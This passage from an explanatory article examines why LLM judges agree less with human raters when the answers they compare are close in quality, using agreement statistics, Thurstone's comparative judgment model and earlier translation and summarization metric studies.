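# Why automated and human judges disagree more as the outputs they compare improve

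## How pairwise judging works and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, used to grade the output of other language models. Developers use LLM judges because most chatbot requests have no answer key. A program can check a multiple-choice answer but not a travel blog post or an explanation of inflation. Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead and compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones. They usually report the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the judge and the person gave the same verdict.

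Agreement rates are high when one answer is plainly better than the other and much lower when the two are close in quality, as answers from two strong models mostly are. The lower rate could mean that the judge has failed or only that the question has become harder. Which explanation is right depends first on what the judge does and what counts as agreement.

### What the judge receives and returns

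*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes the text prompts used for its model judges. In pairwise comparison, the prompt instructs the model to judge impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to let the order or length of the answers affect its decision. The user's question and two answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, follow. The model writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. In single-answer scoring, the model sees one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

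Scoring answers individually takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs. Ten models need ten scores per question but forty-five pairwise comparisons, and an evaluator can always turn scores into pairwise verdicts by picking the answer with the higher score. However, close answers tend to get the same score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested one GPT-5 judge both ways on 7,000 pairs of answers. Scoring out of 100 left 59.8% of the pairs tied, because the judge used only about twenty distinct values, while direct comparison left 3.9% tied. When each method picked a winner, scoring matched the reference labels 75.2% of the time and direct comparison 81.1%. With each tie counted as half right, the figures were 60.5% and 80.6%.

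*PersEvalBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Five judges evaluated 403 pairs in which one answer made appropriate use of what the system knew about the user and the other did not. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, the right answer scored higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. They picked the right answer 89.0% of the time when they compared the two directly.

However, a pairwise verdict can contradict the scores for the same answers instead of refining them. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases in which the lower-scoring answer wins the direct comparison, and cycles in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

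Pairwise verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same judges saw it second. The standard precaution is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only when the same answer won in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted. A "tie" in their data can therefore mean either that GPT-4 rated the answers equal or that its verdict changed with the order. Assigning the order at random requires only one judgment per pair, and the effect evens out over many pairs, but order can still sway any single verdict. Many evaluators seem to do neither. In Anand's audit of published work, only 15.9% of papers with a judged comparison reported controlling the order.

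### Agreement rate, kappa and correlation

The agreement rate is commonly calculated either with or without ties. With ties, each judge chooses A, B or tie, and two judges guessing evenly at random would agree a third of the time. Without ties, the evaluator discards every pair that either judge called a tie, and random guesses would agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ the rate that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

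$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correlation, usually Pearson's *r*, measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It suits scores best, but it also works on verdicts if a verdict for A counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a verdict for B as −1.

An invented example shows how far these measures can differ. A person and two LLM judges, X and Y, each give verdicts on the same 100 pairs. X never calls a tie and Y calls many.

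| Person's verdict | X: A | X: tie | X: B | Y: A | Y: tie | Y: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 pairs) | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Tie (20 pairs) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B (40 pairs) | 6 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If ties count, X matches the person on 34 + 34 = 68 pairs and Y on 20 + 20 + 20 = 60, so X looks better. If ties are excluded, X matches on 68 of its remaining 80 pairs (85%) and Y on all 40 of its remaining pairs (100%), so Y looks better.

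X picks A half the time and B half the time, so its chance agreement with the person is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, and its kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.47. The same steps for Y give a chance agreement of 0.28 and a kappa of 0.44, only slightly lower than X's. Y again has the higher correlation, at 0.71 against 0.63.

All of these figures are correct. Y never contradicts the person but calls 60 pairs ties, while X always picks a winner and 12 times picks the answer the person thought worse. Which judge is preferable depends on whether a wrong winner is worse than no winner. The "without ties" figure also depends on whose ties are dropped. An evaluator who drops only the pairs that the person called a tie, and counts Y's ties as misses, would report 50% for Y instead of 100%.

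Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of cases. If both use the two possible verdicts equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If both favor the same verdict and give it 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.44. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object to kappa for this reason when the task is to label single answers. They consider plain accuracy suitable for pairwise comparison, where the two labels are balanced by construction.

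Correlation does not detect a constant offset, so a judge that marks every answer one point lower than a person does correlates perfectly with that person but never gives the same score. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the average size of the judge's error alongside correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 LLM judges that scored answers against a known correct one. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. The kappa between humans was 0.80.

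A correlation over a whole dataset can also be high because the judge's scores and the reference labels agree about which prompts draw good or bad answers, which doesn't help in picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main dataset of 5,000 prompts, the scores and labels largely agreed about which prompts drew good or bad answers from every model. They correlated at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

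Published figures include all of these measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, lists nine of them and finds a median kappa of 0.78 across the ten reviewed studies that report kappa. That median is of little use for predicting how the same judges would do on close pairs, or for comparing them with judges in a study that reports only raw agreement.

### The 2023 MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena study

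Zheng and colleagues reported the figure that did most to establish LLM judges, "over 80% agreement" with people. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a second turn that follows up on the first, such as a request to rewrite the previous answer so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The human judges were 58 expert labelers, mostly graduate students, who each compared pairs of answers on at least 20 random questions. They could skip a few questions and were asked to use the tie button sparingly. They cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers switched the second time.

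| First-turn answers on MT-Bench | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a labeler | 85% | 66% |
| Two labelers | 81% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

Agreement on second turns was almost the same, except that with ties included, the two labelers agreed with each other one percentage point more often than GPT-4 agreed with a labeler. The widely cited 85% figure covers only the 859 of 1,343 first-turn comparisons in which GPT-4 and the labeler both picked a winner. The published percentages imply that both called a tie in roughly a third of the remaining comparisons, and that only one of them picked a winner in the other two thirds.

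As Zheng and colleagues explain, a judge that tends to side with the majority can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people, against 81% between people, therefore does not show that it judges better than they do. During vote collection, when a labeler's choice differed from GPT-4's, the interface showed GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Labelers said yes in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Any changed votes that were counted would also have raised GPT-4's figure.

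The second half of the study used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitor 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, reached 83% excluding ties but only 54% including them. It picked a clear winner less often, which can't be seen from the figure that excludes ties.

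The result has barely changed after three years of better models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges with MT-Bench's human votes, including frontier models from early 2026, with extended reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, excluding pairs that people had called ties. Kappa ranged from only 0.38 to 0.51, and Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to agreement by chance.

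Correcting for chance cannot explain the whole gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. At the chance level of one third reported for MT-Bench, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, which is very close to GPT-4's 2023 figure with ties included. Most of the gap probably comes from leaving ties out of one number and keeping them in the other, as with judge X in the table above.

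The most relevant result comes from Zheng and colleagues, who grouped the votes by model pair, excluded ties, and plotted GPT-4's agreement with people against the difference between the two models' win rates. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

The 85% is an average over the pairs tested, which were often unequal in quality. On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, with GPT-4 as the grader, GPT-4 scored 8.99 and LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of unequal ones. Its overall agreement would be 84% on a test set split evenly between the two, but about 73% if nine pairs in ten were close, as they might be among this year's leading models.

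The breakdown does not show why agreement falls when the models are more evenly matched. It sorts pairs by the models that wrote the answers, and two evenly matched models can still produce one good answer and one bad one to the same question. Several things could also change together as the models get closer in quality. The simplest explanation is that a judge of fixed skill makes more errors when the difference between answers is smaller, and a short formula gives the size of this effect. Another is that people also disagree more about close pairs, which makes the human labels a less reliable standard. A third is that answers from two strong models may contain mathematics or code that the judge cannot check. The last is that bias toward the first or longer answer decides more verdicts when the answers differ little in other ways. There is a hint of this in the 2023 data, where GPT-4 contradicted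 itself after the answers were swapped far more often for closely matched models than for unequal ones.

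## Why a smaller quality gap lowers agreement

In the 1920s, psychologists worked out how the error rate in a comparison depends on the size of the difference. Their mathematics applies equally well to people comparing weights or essays and to language models comparing chatbot answers. A smaller difference lowers agreement even more than it lowers either judge's accuracy. For example, two judges who each pick the better answer 60% of the time and make mistakes independently agree on only 52% of pairs.

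### The discrimination model

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered a person who compares the same two handwriting samples many times and does not always prefer the same one. He supposed that the impression each sample makes varies slightly around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. This variation often changes the verdict when the two typical values are close, but rarely does when they are far apart.

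Thurstone's law relates the distance between the typical values, $S_1$ and $S_2$, to how often sample 1 wins:

$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much the impressions of each sample vary, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions in a single comparison. $x_{12}$ is the share of wins converted into standard deviations of a bell curve, so a 50% share becomes 0 and an 84% share becomes 1. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the impressions of all samples vary equally and independently. A sample that wins 76% of the time is then better by one standard deviation of a single sample's impressions.

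The same reasoning works in the other direction, from a known gap to a predicted verdict. Let Δ be the quality gap between two answers, positive if the first is better. The judge's impression of the gap differs from Δ by a fixed bias *b*, positive if it favors the first answer, and by random noise with standard deviation σ. The judge picks the first answer if the total is above zero, which happens with probability

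$$P(\text{first}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With no bias, a judge picks the better answer 84% of the time when the gap equals σ, and 98% of the time when it is twice σ.

The bias term comes from signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a standard 1966 textbook. In the account that Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects*, give of it, an observer reports a faint signal whenever noisy evidence passes a cutoff. An observer with a low cutoff catches more real signals and also raises more false alarms, without being any better at telling the two apart. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, applies this separation to language models. In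 a pairwise comparison, *b* does the work of the cutoff, and the ratio Δ/σ is the judge's sensitivity, or d′, for that pair. (Some textbooks measure the noise in each answer instead of the noise in the comparison, which makes d′ larger by a factor of √2.)

Chatbot rankings usually rely on the closely related Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve of almost the same shape. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each LLM judge its own multiplier γ on the difference between two models' scores. A judge with a large γ reliably prefers the higher-scoring model even when the difference is small, while a judge with γ near zero chooses almost at random. γ therefore corresponds to 1/σ. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures how well a judge separates models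 along the ranking implied by all the judges together, which may not be correct.

Developers can set up an LLM judge to give the same verdict on the same pair nearly every time. The noise model still applies to such a judge if "noise" means the variation from one pair to another. Among a hundred pairs with the same quality gap, the judge will overrate the worse answer in some, for reasons particular to those answers. Thurstone took a similar step when he extended his law from one person judging repeatedly to a group of people judging once each.

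Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tested judges on pairs of answers with known quality gaps. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and the better answer in a pair met all the requirements the worse one did, plus one to five more. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, picked the better answer 61% of the time when the answers differed by one requirement and every time when they differed by five. Two larger Qwen models picked it 100% and 94% of the time at a difference of one. The same pair can therefore be hard for one judge and easy for another, because the difficulty depends on the gap relative to the judge's own noise.

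### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose a person picks the better answer with probability $p_H$ and an LLM judge with probability $p_J$, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p_H\,p_J + (1-p_H)(1-p_J) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p_H - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_J - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second form is more useful because each bracket is one judge's edge over guessing. Agreement exceeds 50% by twice the product of the two edges, so if either judge is guessing, agreement is 50% no matter how accurate the other is.

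Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) proved a more general result for any set of yes-or-no classifiers in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. They wanted to find out which classifiers were most accurate without having the right answers. Each agreement rate depends on the product of two judges' edges, so three judges give three products, which are enough to work out all three accuracies. This works only if the judges' errors are independent.

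The table gives the predicted figures for two judges with the same noise (σ = 1) and no bias.

| Quality gap Δ | Each judge picks the better answer | The two judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 96% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 52% |
| 0 | (no better answer) | 50% |

Agreement falls faster than accuracy because it depends on both edges at once. Near zero, Φ is almost a straight line, and each judge's edge is about 0.4 × Δ/σ. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, a later paper by Thurstone, makes the same point about a single judge, whose preferences barely depart from an even split when two items are nearly equal. Multiplying the two edges gives

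$$A \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.32\,\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma_H\,\sigma_J}$$

Halving a small quality gap roughly halves each judge's accuracy above chance, but it cuts the judges' agreement above chance to about a quarter. When Δ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, agreement above chance falls from 7.3 percentage points to 1.9.

This makes agreement a poor way to detect skill on close pairs. A judge that is right 60% of the time can be quite useful over many comparisons, and a hundred pairs with a reliable answer key would probably be enough to distinguish it from random guessing. Without a key, an evaluator would see only 52% agreement between it and a similar judge. Even with a thousand pairs, the standard error would be 1.6 points, so the evaluator could not be sure that either judge was doing better than chance.

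The formula applies to pairs with similar gaps, not to average accuracy over a mixed test set. If half the pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.25, each judge is right 79% of the time. Entering 79% for both judges gives 67% agreement, but they actually agree 74% of the time. Both judges make most of their mistakes on the close pairs, so their errors are correlated over the whole set even though they are independent within each half.

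An agreement rate also doesn't show which judge is making the mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time on closely matched MT-Bench models. If all those pairs had the same quality gap, GPT-4 and the person could each have been right 82% of the time. It is also possible that one was always right and the other was right 70% of the time.

### The limit that human noise sets

For a perfect judge, $p_J$ is 1, so $A = p_H$. This is the highest agreement possible for a judge whose errors are independent of the person's, as long as the person is right more than half the time. At a gap of 0.5, a perfect judge would agree with one person 69% of the time, and the person would be wrong the other 31%. At a gap of 0.25, the limit is 60%.

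Two people with the same level of noise in their judgments would agree with each other even less often, 57% of the time at a quality gap of 0.5. An LLM judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other might just be less noisy than they are.

Noise in human votes also makes improvements in the judge harder to detect. Each additional percentage point of judge accuracy raises agreement by $2(p_H - \tfrac{1}{2})$ points, which is 0.38 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.20 at a gap of 0.25. At the smaller gap, making a judge ten points more accurate would raise its agreement with single human votes by only two points.

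The limit on agreement can be low in practice. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other only 56% of the time. If they shared the same idea of persuasiveness and differed only through noise, each picked the better argument about 67% of the time, and even a perfect judge would match any one of them no more often than that. On pairs with a large quality gap, people were more consistent, and the LLM judge's choice correlated more strongly with the share of people who preferred an argument (0.66, against 0.49 overall). However, the gaps were defined by the judge's own earlier ratings, so the large-gap pairs tended to be ones where it had rated the two arguments very differently.

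Having more people judge each pair raises the limit, because their independent errors partly cancel out. At a gap of 0.5, a majority vote of five people would pick the better answer 83% of the time, against 69% for one person. At a gap of 0.25, the majority would reach 68%. Averaging several people's scores raises the limit in the same way. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that when 80 raters scored the fluency of second-language speech, a single rater's scores correlated at only 0.62 with the average of all 80, while a perfect scorer could reach about 0.99. The reported reliability of a single rater, 0.37, implies that the same perfect scorer would correlate at only about 0.61 with one rater.

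### Verdicts that allow ties

Thurstone's law covers comparisons in which the judge must pick a winner. A simple extension lets a judge call a tie when the perceived gap is smaller than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same noise as before, two judges would give the same verdict (A, B or tie) on 87% of pairs at a gap of 2 and on 35% at a gap of 0.25. Most disagreements at a gap of 0.25 would be mild, with one judge picking a winner and the other calling a tie (47% of pairs). The judges would pick opposite winners on 18% of pairs.

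Real disagreements follow a similar pattern. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared an LLM judge with the majority of human annotators on caregiving conversations. They disagreed on 75 pairs. In 51 of these, the humans called a tie and the judge narrowly favored one side. The judge and the humans picked opposite winners in only 6% of all the pairs compared. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) used passages with known relevance grades and found that LLM judges called more ties as the grades got closer. Their tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45%, but when they picked a winner, even the weakest judge was right more than 85% of the time.

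The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the judge. When Usami and colleagues gave one of the Qwen models stricter instructions, it stopped preferring one answer over another when both met the same requirements. But when one answer met one more requirement than the other, the model picked the better answer 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it now declared ties instead. A change of prompt can therefore lower agreement on close pairs even if the judge can distinguish the answers as well as before.

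### Why a fixed bias matters more on close pairs

Suppose a judge has a bias of 0.5 toward the first answer, again with σ = 1, and the better answer comes second. At a gap of 2, the bias lowers the better answer's chance of winning from 98% to 93%. At a gap of 0.25, the bias is twice as large as the gap and lowers that chance from 60% to 40%, so the worse answer usually wins.

If an evaluator has every pair judged in both orders, and the noise is independent in the two runs, the model predicts the following.

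| Gap Δ | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Same answer wins in both orders | Same, with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| 1 | 93% | 69% | 67% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 40% | 45% | 52% |

In the bottom row, the better answer wins both times with probability 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.31 and loses both times with probability 0.23 × 0.60 = 0.14, so the same answer wins both times in 45% of cases. This is below the 50% expected from coin tossing because the bias favors a different answer in each order.

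The last column shows that most of the fall would occur without any bias. Noise alone lowers consistency from 96% to 52%, and the bias removes another 3 points at a gap of 2 and 7 points at a gap of 0.25. More frequent verdict flips among strong models therefore don't show that the judge has become more biased.

The split between noise and bias depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. If a judge misreads an answer the same way in both orders, only bias can flip its verdict. An unbiased judge would then be perfectly consistent at every gap, while the biased judge would be consistent on 94% of pairs at a gap of 2 and 63% at a gap of 0.25. A real LLM judge probably repeats some of its mistakes but not all of them.

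Usami and colleagues also gave the judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. On 58 of these, Llama-3.1-8B picked the same slot in both orders. A bias of about 2.1σ toward one slot would produce this result. If each extra requirement is worth about 1.35σ, that bias would also account for the judge's 61% success when the answers differed by one requirement and its perfect record when they differed by five. Without the bias, the judge would have picked the better answer about 91% of the time at a difference of one. This is a rough fit to a few figures from ten tasks, but it suggests that Llama did poorly on close pairs more because it preferred one slot than because it couldn't tell the answers apart.

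Averaging a judge's verdicts over both answer orders does not fully correct for position bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, define *D* as the share of equally good pairs on which a judge picks the first answer minus the share on which it picks the second. They prove that position bias multiplies a judge's apparent sensitivity near equal quality by about 1 − *D*², even if the judge sees every pair in both orders. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so it appears to have only 36% of its true sensitivity. Averaging cancels the preference for one position, but a small difference in quality can rarely overturn such a strong preference in either order. Across 15 LLM judges, the measured loss of sensitivity closely followed the prediction.

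The formula can also represent length bias, with *b* favoring the longer answer. This bias also determines more verdicts as the gap shrinks, but swapping the order of the answers doesn't cancel it, because the same answer is longer in either order.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the person and the LLM judge are measuring the same quality. Suppose instead that the person weighs accuracy and clarity equally, the judge considers only accuracy, and neither misperceives either quality. If differences in accuracy and clarity are unrelated, normally distributed and equally large on average, the person and the judge will agree on 75% of pairs. Agreement falls as the gap the person sees shrinks, from 98% at two standard deviations to 60% at a quarter of one.

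A noisy judge with σ = 1 would produce these same percentages against a perfect one, although nobody in this example has made an error. Different priorities can therefore look just like poor sensitivity. One way to tell them apart is to collect more judgments of each pair and average them. Averaging removes noise, but a person who values clarity will still disagree with a judge that ignores it. Thurstone saw a version of this problem. He thought his law could cover a group of people as long as prejudices about particular features of the samples did not split the group.

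Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, build this kind of difference into their model. They assume that an LLM judge's score is a rescaled human score plus extra weight on features such as length, sentiment or creativity. An evaluator with a small number of human labels can then estimate the extra weights and correct for them. In the researchers' tests, this correction improved agreement with people for six LLM judges on two benchmarks.

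In some tasks the two scales may have much less in common. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimated the quality of 1,600 summaries separately from human and LLM ratings, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.37. Both sets were quite reliable, so noise is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Agreement also depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had the same five LLM judges and three people rate the same answers on several criteria. On task quality, which is fairly easy to verify, agreement between the LLM judges and people was 88% as high as agreement between people, compared with only 58% and 66% on two more subjective criteria.

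The model also assumes that the noise is the same for every pair. Thurstone warned against taking this for granted. In his example from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, sample B beats sample A in 71% of comparisons and sample C beats B in 71%, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times as large as the gap between A and B. The win rates are equal despite the larger gap because impressions of the better samples vary more.

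There is some evidence of uneven noise in language models. Cacioli tested three small models on factual questions, using the probability a model gave its answer as the measure of evidence. This probability varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions, though the study did not involve pairwise judging. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* found almost no relationship, after allowing for quality, between which summaries were hard for people to rate and which were hard for LLM judges.

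In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone treated a comparison as depending mainly on the gap between two items and the variability of each. The formula uses only the ratio of gap to variability, so doubling the variability for both judges lowers agreement as much as halving the gap. If answers from stronger models are harder to assess, agreement could fall without the gap shrinking.

The last assumption is that the judges' errors are independent. When they are not, agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a person and an LLM judge both have a bias of 1 toward the longer answer, the quality gap is 0.25, and the better answer is the longer one in half of the pairs. With σ = 1, the bias lowers each judge's accuracy from 60% to 56% but raises their agreement from 52% to 73%. An evaluator who chose between a biased and an unbiased LLM judge by their agreement with this person would choose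 the biased one.

Parisi and colleagues studied an extreme case, a "cartel" of classifiers that all aim at the same wrong target. How often the members agree depends on how closely each one follows the target, not on whether the target is right. LLM judges can behave this way without coordination, since many of them learned from similar data. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compared a majority vote of eight LLM judges with the best single judge. The vote matched human labels 47.9% of the time in one condition and 50.4% in the other, against 48.1% and 50.3% for the best judge alone. Eight judges with similar skill and independent errors should have gained several points from voting, so these eight probably shared many errors.

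## Telling a narrower gap from a higher quality level

As models improve, the quality level of the answers a judge compares rises. The quality gap between those answers may also narrow, but that is a separate change. Answers rated 3 and 4 out of 10 have the same gap as answers rated 8 and 9, but a much lower level. The discrimination model predicts that a narrower gap alone will lower agreement, provided the judges' noise stays the same.

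If a narrower gap causes the fall in agreement, an evaluator can still rely on the judge to compare excellent answers when one is clearly better, and the judge would have done no better on two poor answers that were just as close in quality. If the higher quality level causes it, the judge will do worse on strong answers even when the gap between them is wide.

Researchers in machine translation and text summarization argued about this from 2019 onward, before LLM judges were common. The judges they studied were automatic metrics, programs that mostly score a text by its similarity to one written by a person.

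### Translation metrics and the best systems

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition between translation systems and another between the metrics that score them. In 2019 the competition covered 233 systems in 18 language pairs. In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared each metric's scores for the systems with people's average ratings. The best-known metric, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human translation. Across all 22 English–German systems, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 0.969. When Ma and colleagues removed the worst systems step by step, the correlation was below 0.5 for the best ten systems and negative for the best six and the best four.

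They concluded that, if the human ratings were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. But the common metrics' correlation with human ratings showed a clear decline in only seven of the 18 language pairs. English–Czech and English–Russian were among those without a strong decline, and for English–Chinese the correlation rose as the weaker systems dropped out.

Removing the worst systems raises the average quality of the rest, but it also brings them closer together and leaves fewer of them. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, therefore kept the number of systems fixed. They calculated the correlation between metric and human scores for the four worst systems, then moved up one system at a time until they reached the four best, and repeated this with groups of eight. The correlation showed no consistent trend in any language pair, though it should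 have fallen if metrics had trouble with high quality.

The correlation varied widely between small groups of systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the second- to fifth-best systems and −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. Such swings are expected with four data points. If the true correlation were 0.5, 95% of samples of four would give a correlation between about −0.9 and 0.99. Mathur and colleagues concluded that WMT had too few systems per language pair to show whether metrics get less reliable as quality rises. Their result removes the evidence for a large effect of quality level but doesn't rule out a small one.

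The results across languages also fit poorly with the idea that high quality causes the disagreement. The best systems came close to human translators in four language pairs. As weaker systems were removed, the correlation between automated and human scores fell in two of these pairs, stayed level in one and rose in the other. It also fell for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality.

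A few very bad systems explain part of the original result. Almost any metric gives a very bad system a low score, and a single point far from the rest can produce a high correlation. When Mathur and colleagues removed two such systems from the English–German set, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so its earlier correlation showed only that it scored very bad systems lower than the rest.

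Studies of individual sentences also don't support the idea that high quality is the problem. *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2019) found that metrics were on average better at assessing good translations than poor ones. A poor translation shares few words with the human one, so a metric has little evidence to use. It also contains more kinds of error, whose seriousness is hard to weigh. People judged the poor translations less consistently too.

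The WMT data allow a rough comparison without narrow gaps, because Ma and colleagues limited their sentence-level tests to pairs of translations that people had rated more than 25 points apart on a 100-point scale. Converted into agreement rates, the published rank correlations for YiSi-1, one of the best metrics, imply that it gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in 58% of the German–English pairs and 79% of the English–Russian pairs. These were its lowest and highest results across 18 language pairs, and in both cases the best systems were close to human quality. The languages differ in other ways, but high quality did not prevent good agreement for English–Russian.

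### How a narrow range lowers a correlation

A correlation falls when an evaluator keeps only items from a narrow band of quality, even if the judge is as accurate as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a judge's scores reflect true quality plus random noise, and correlate with quality at *r* over the full set. Quality then accounts for a share *r*² of the variance in the scores, and noise for the remaining 1 − *r*². Now keep a band in which the standard deviation of quality is only *u* times what it was. The contribution of quality shrinks to *r*²*u*² while the noise stays the same, so the new correlation is

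$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If *r* is 0.9 and the judge's errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to about 0.53 in a band with 30% of the original spread, and to 0.20 in a band with 10%.

The quality level does not appear in the formula, so a narrow band of poor items lowers the correlation as much as a narrow band of excellent ones. An evaluator can therefore calculate how far the correlation should fall among the top systems if only the spread has changed. If it falls much further, the judge may be noisier on strong answers or responding to something other than quality. For English–German, range restriction would lower BLEU's correlation from 0.969 to 0.5 if the ten best systems had about 15% of the spread of the full set. That is possible, because one extremely poor system greatly widened the spread of the full set.

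However, range restriction cannot turn a positive correlation negative, so BLEU's negative correlation among the top four English–German systems needs another explanation. Chance is an obvious candidate with so few systems. The formula assumes the noise is equally large everywhere and that the evaluator chose the band by true quality, not by the judge's own scores. The second assumption caused problems in the research on summaries.

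### The dispute over summarization metrics

In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) noticed that summarization researchers still chose their metrics using human ratings from 2008 and 2009. Newer systems wrote better summaries than nearly all those in the old data. No human ratings existed for summaries this good, so he tested whether the metrics agreed with each other.

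He used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and selects candidates, to produce summaries that scored well on each of five metrics. The resulting 160,523 summaries ranged from random selections of sentences to summaries with nearly the best possible scores. From these he took about 102 top summaries per topic, each of which beat a standard baseline program on at least one metric. He measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two metrics rank the summaries in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

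The metrics agreed well on the old summaries but poorly on the top group. The τ between ROUGE-2 and JS-2, which both compare pairs of adjacent words, fell from 0.89 on the old summaries to 0.28 on the top group. The τ between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of shared words, fell from 0.53 to −0.19. Six of the ten pairs of metrics had a negative τ in the top group.

Peyrard considered whether a narrow range of scores could explain the disagreement and rejected the idea. His top group covered 38% of the full range, compared with 35% for the old summaries, and it also had more summaries per topic.

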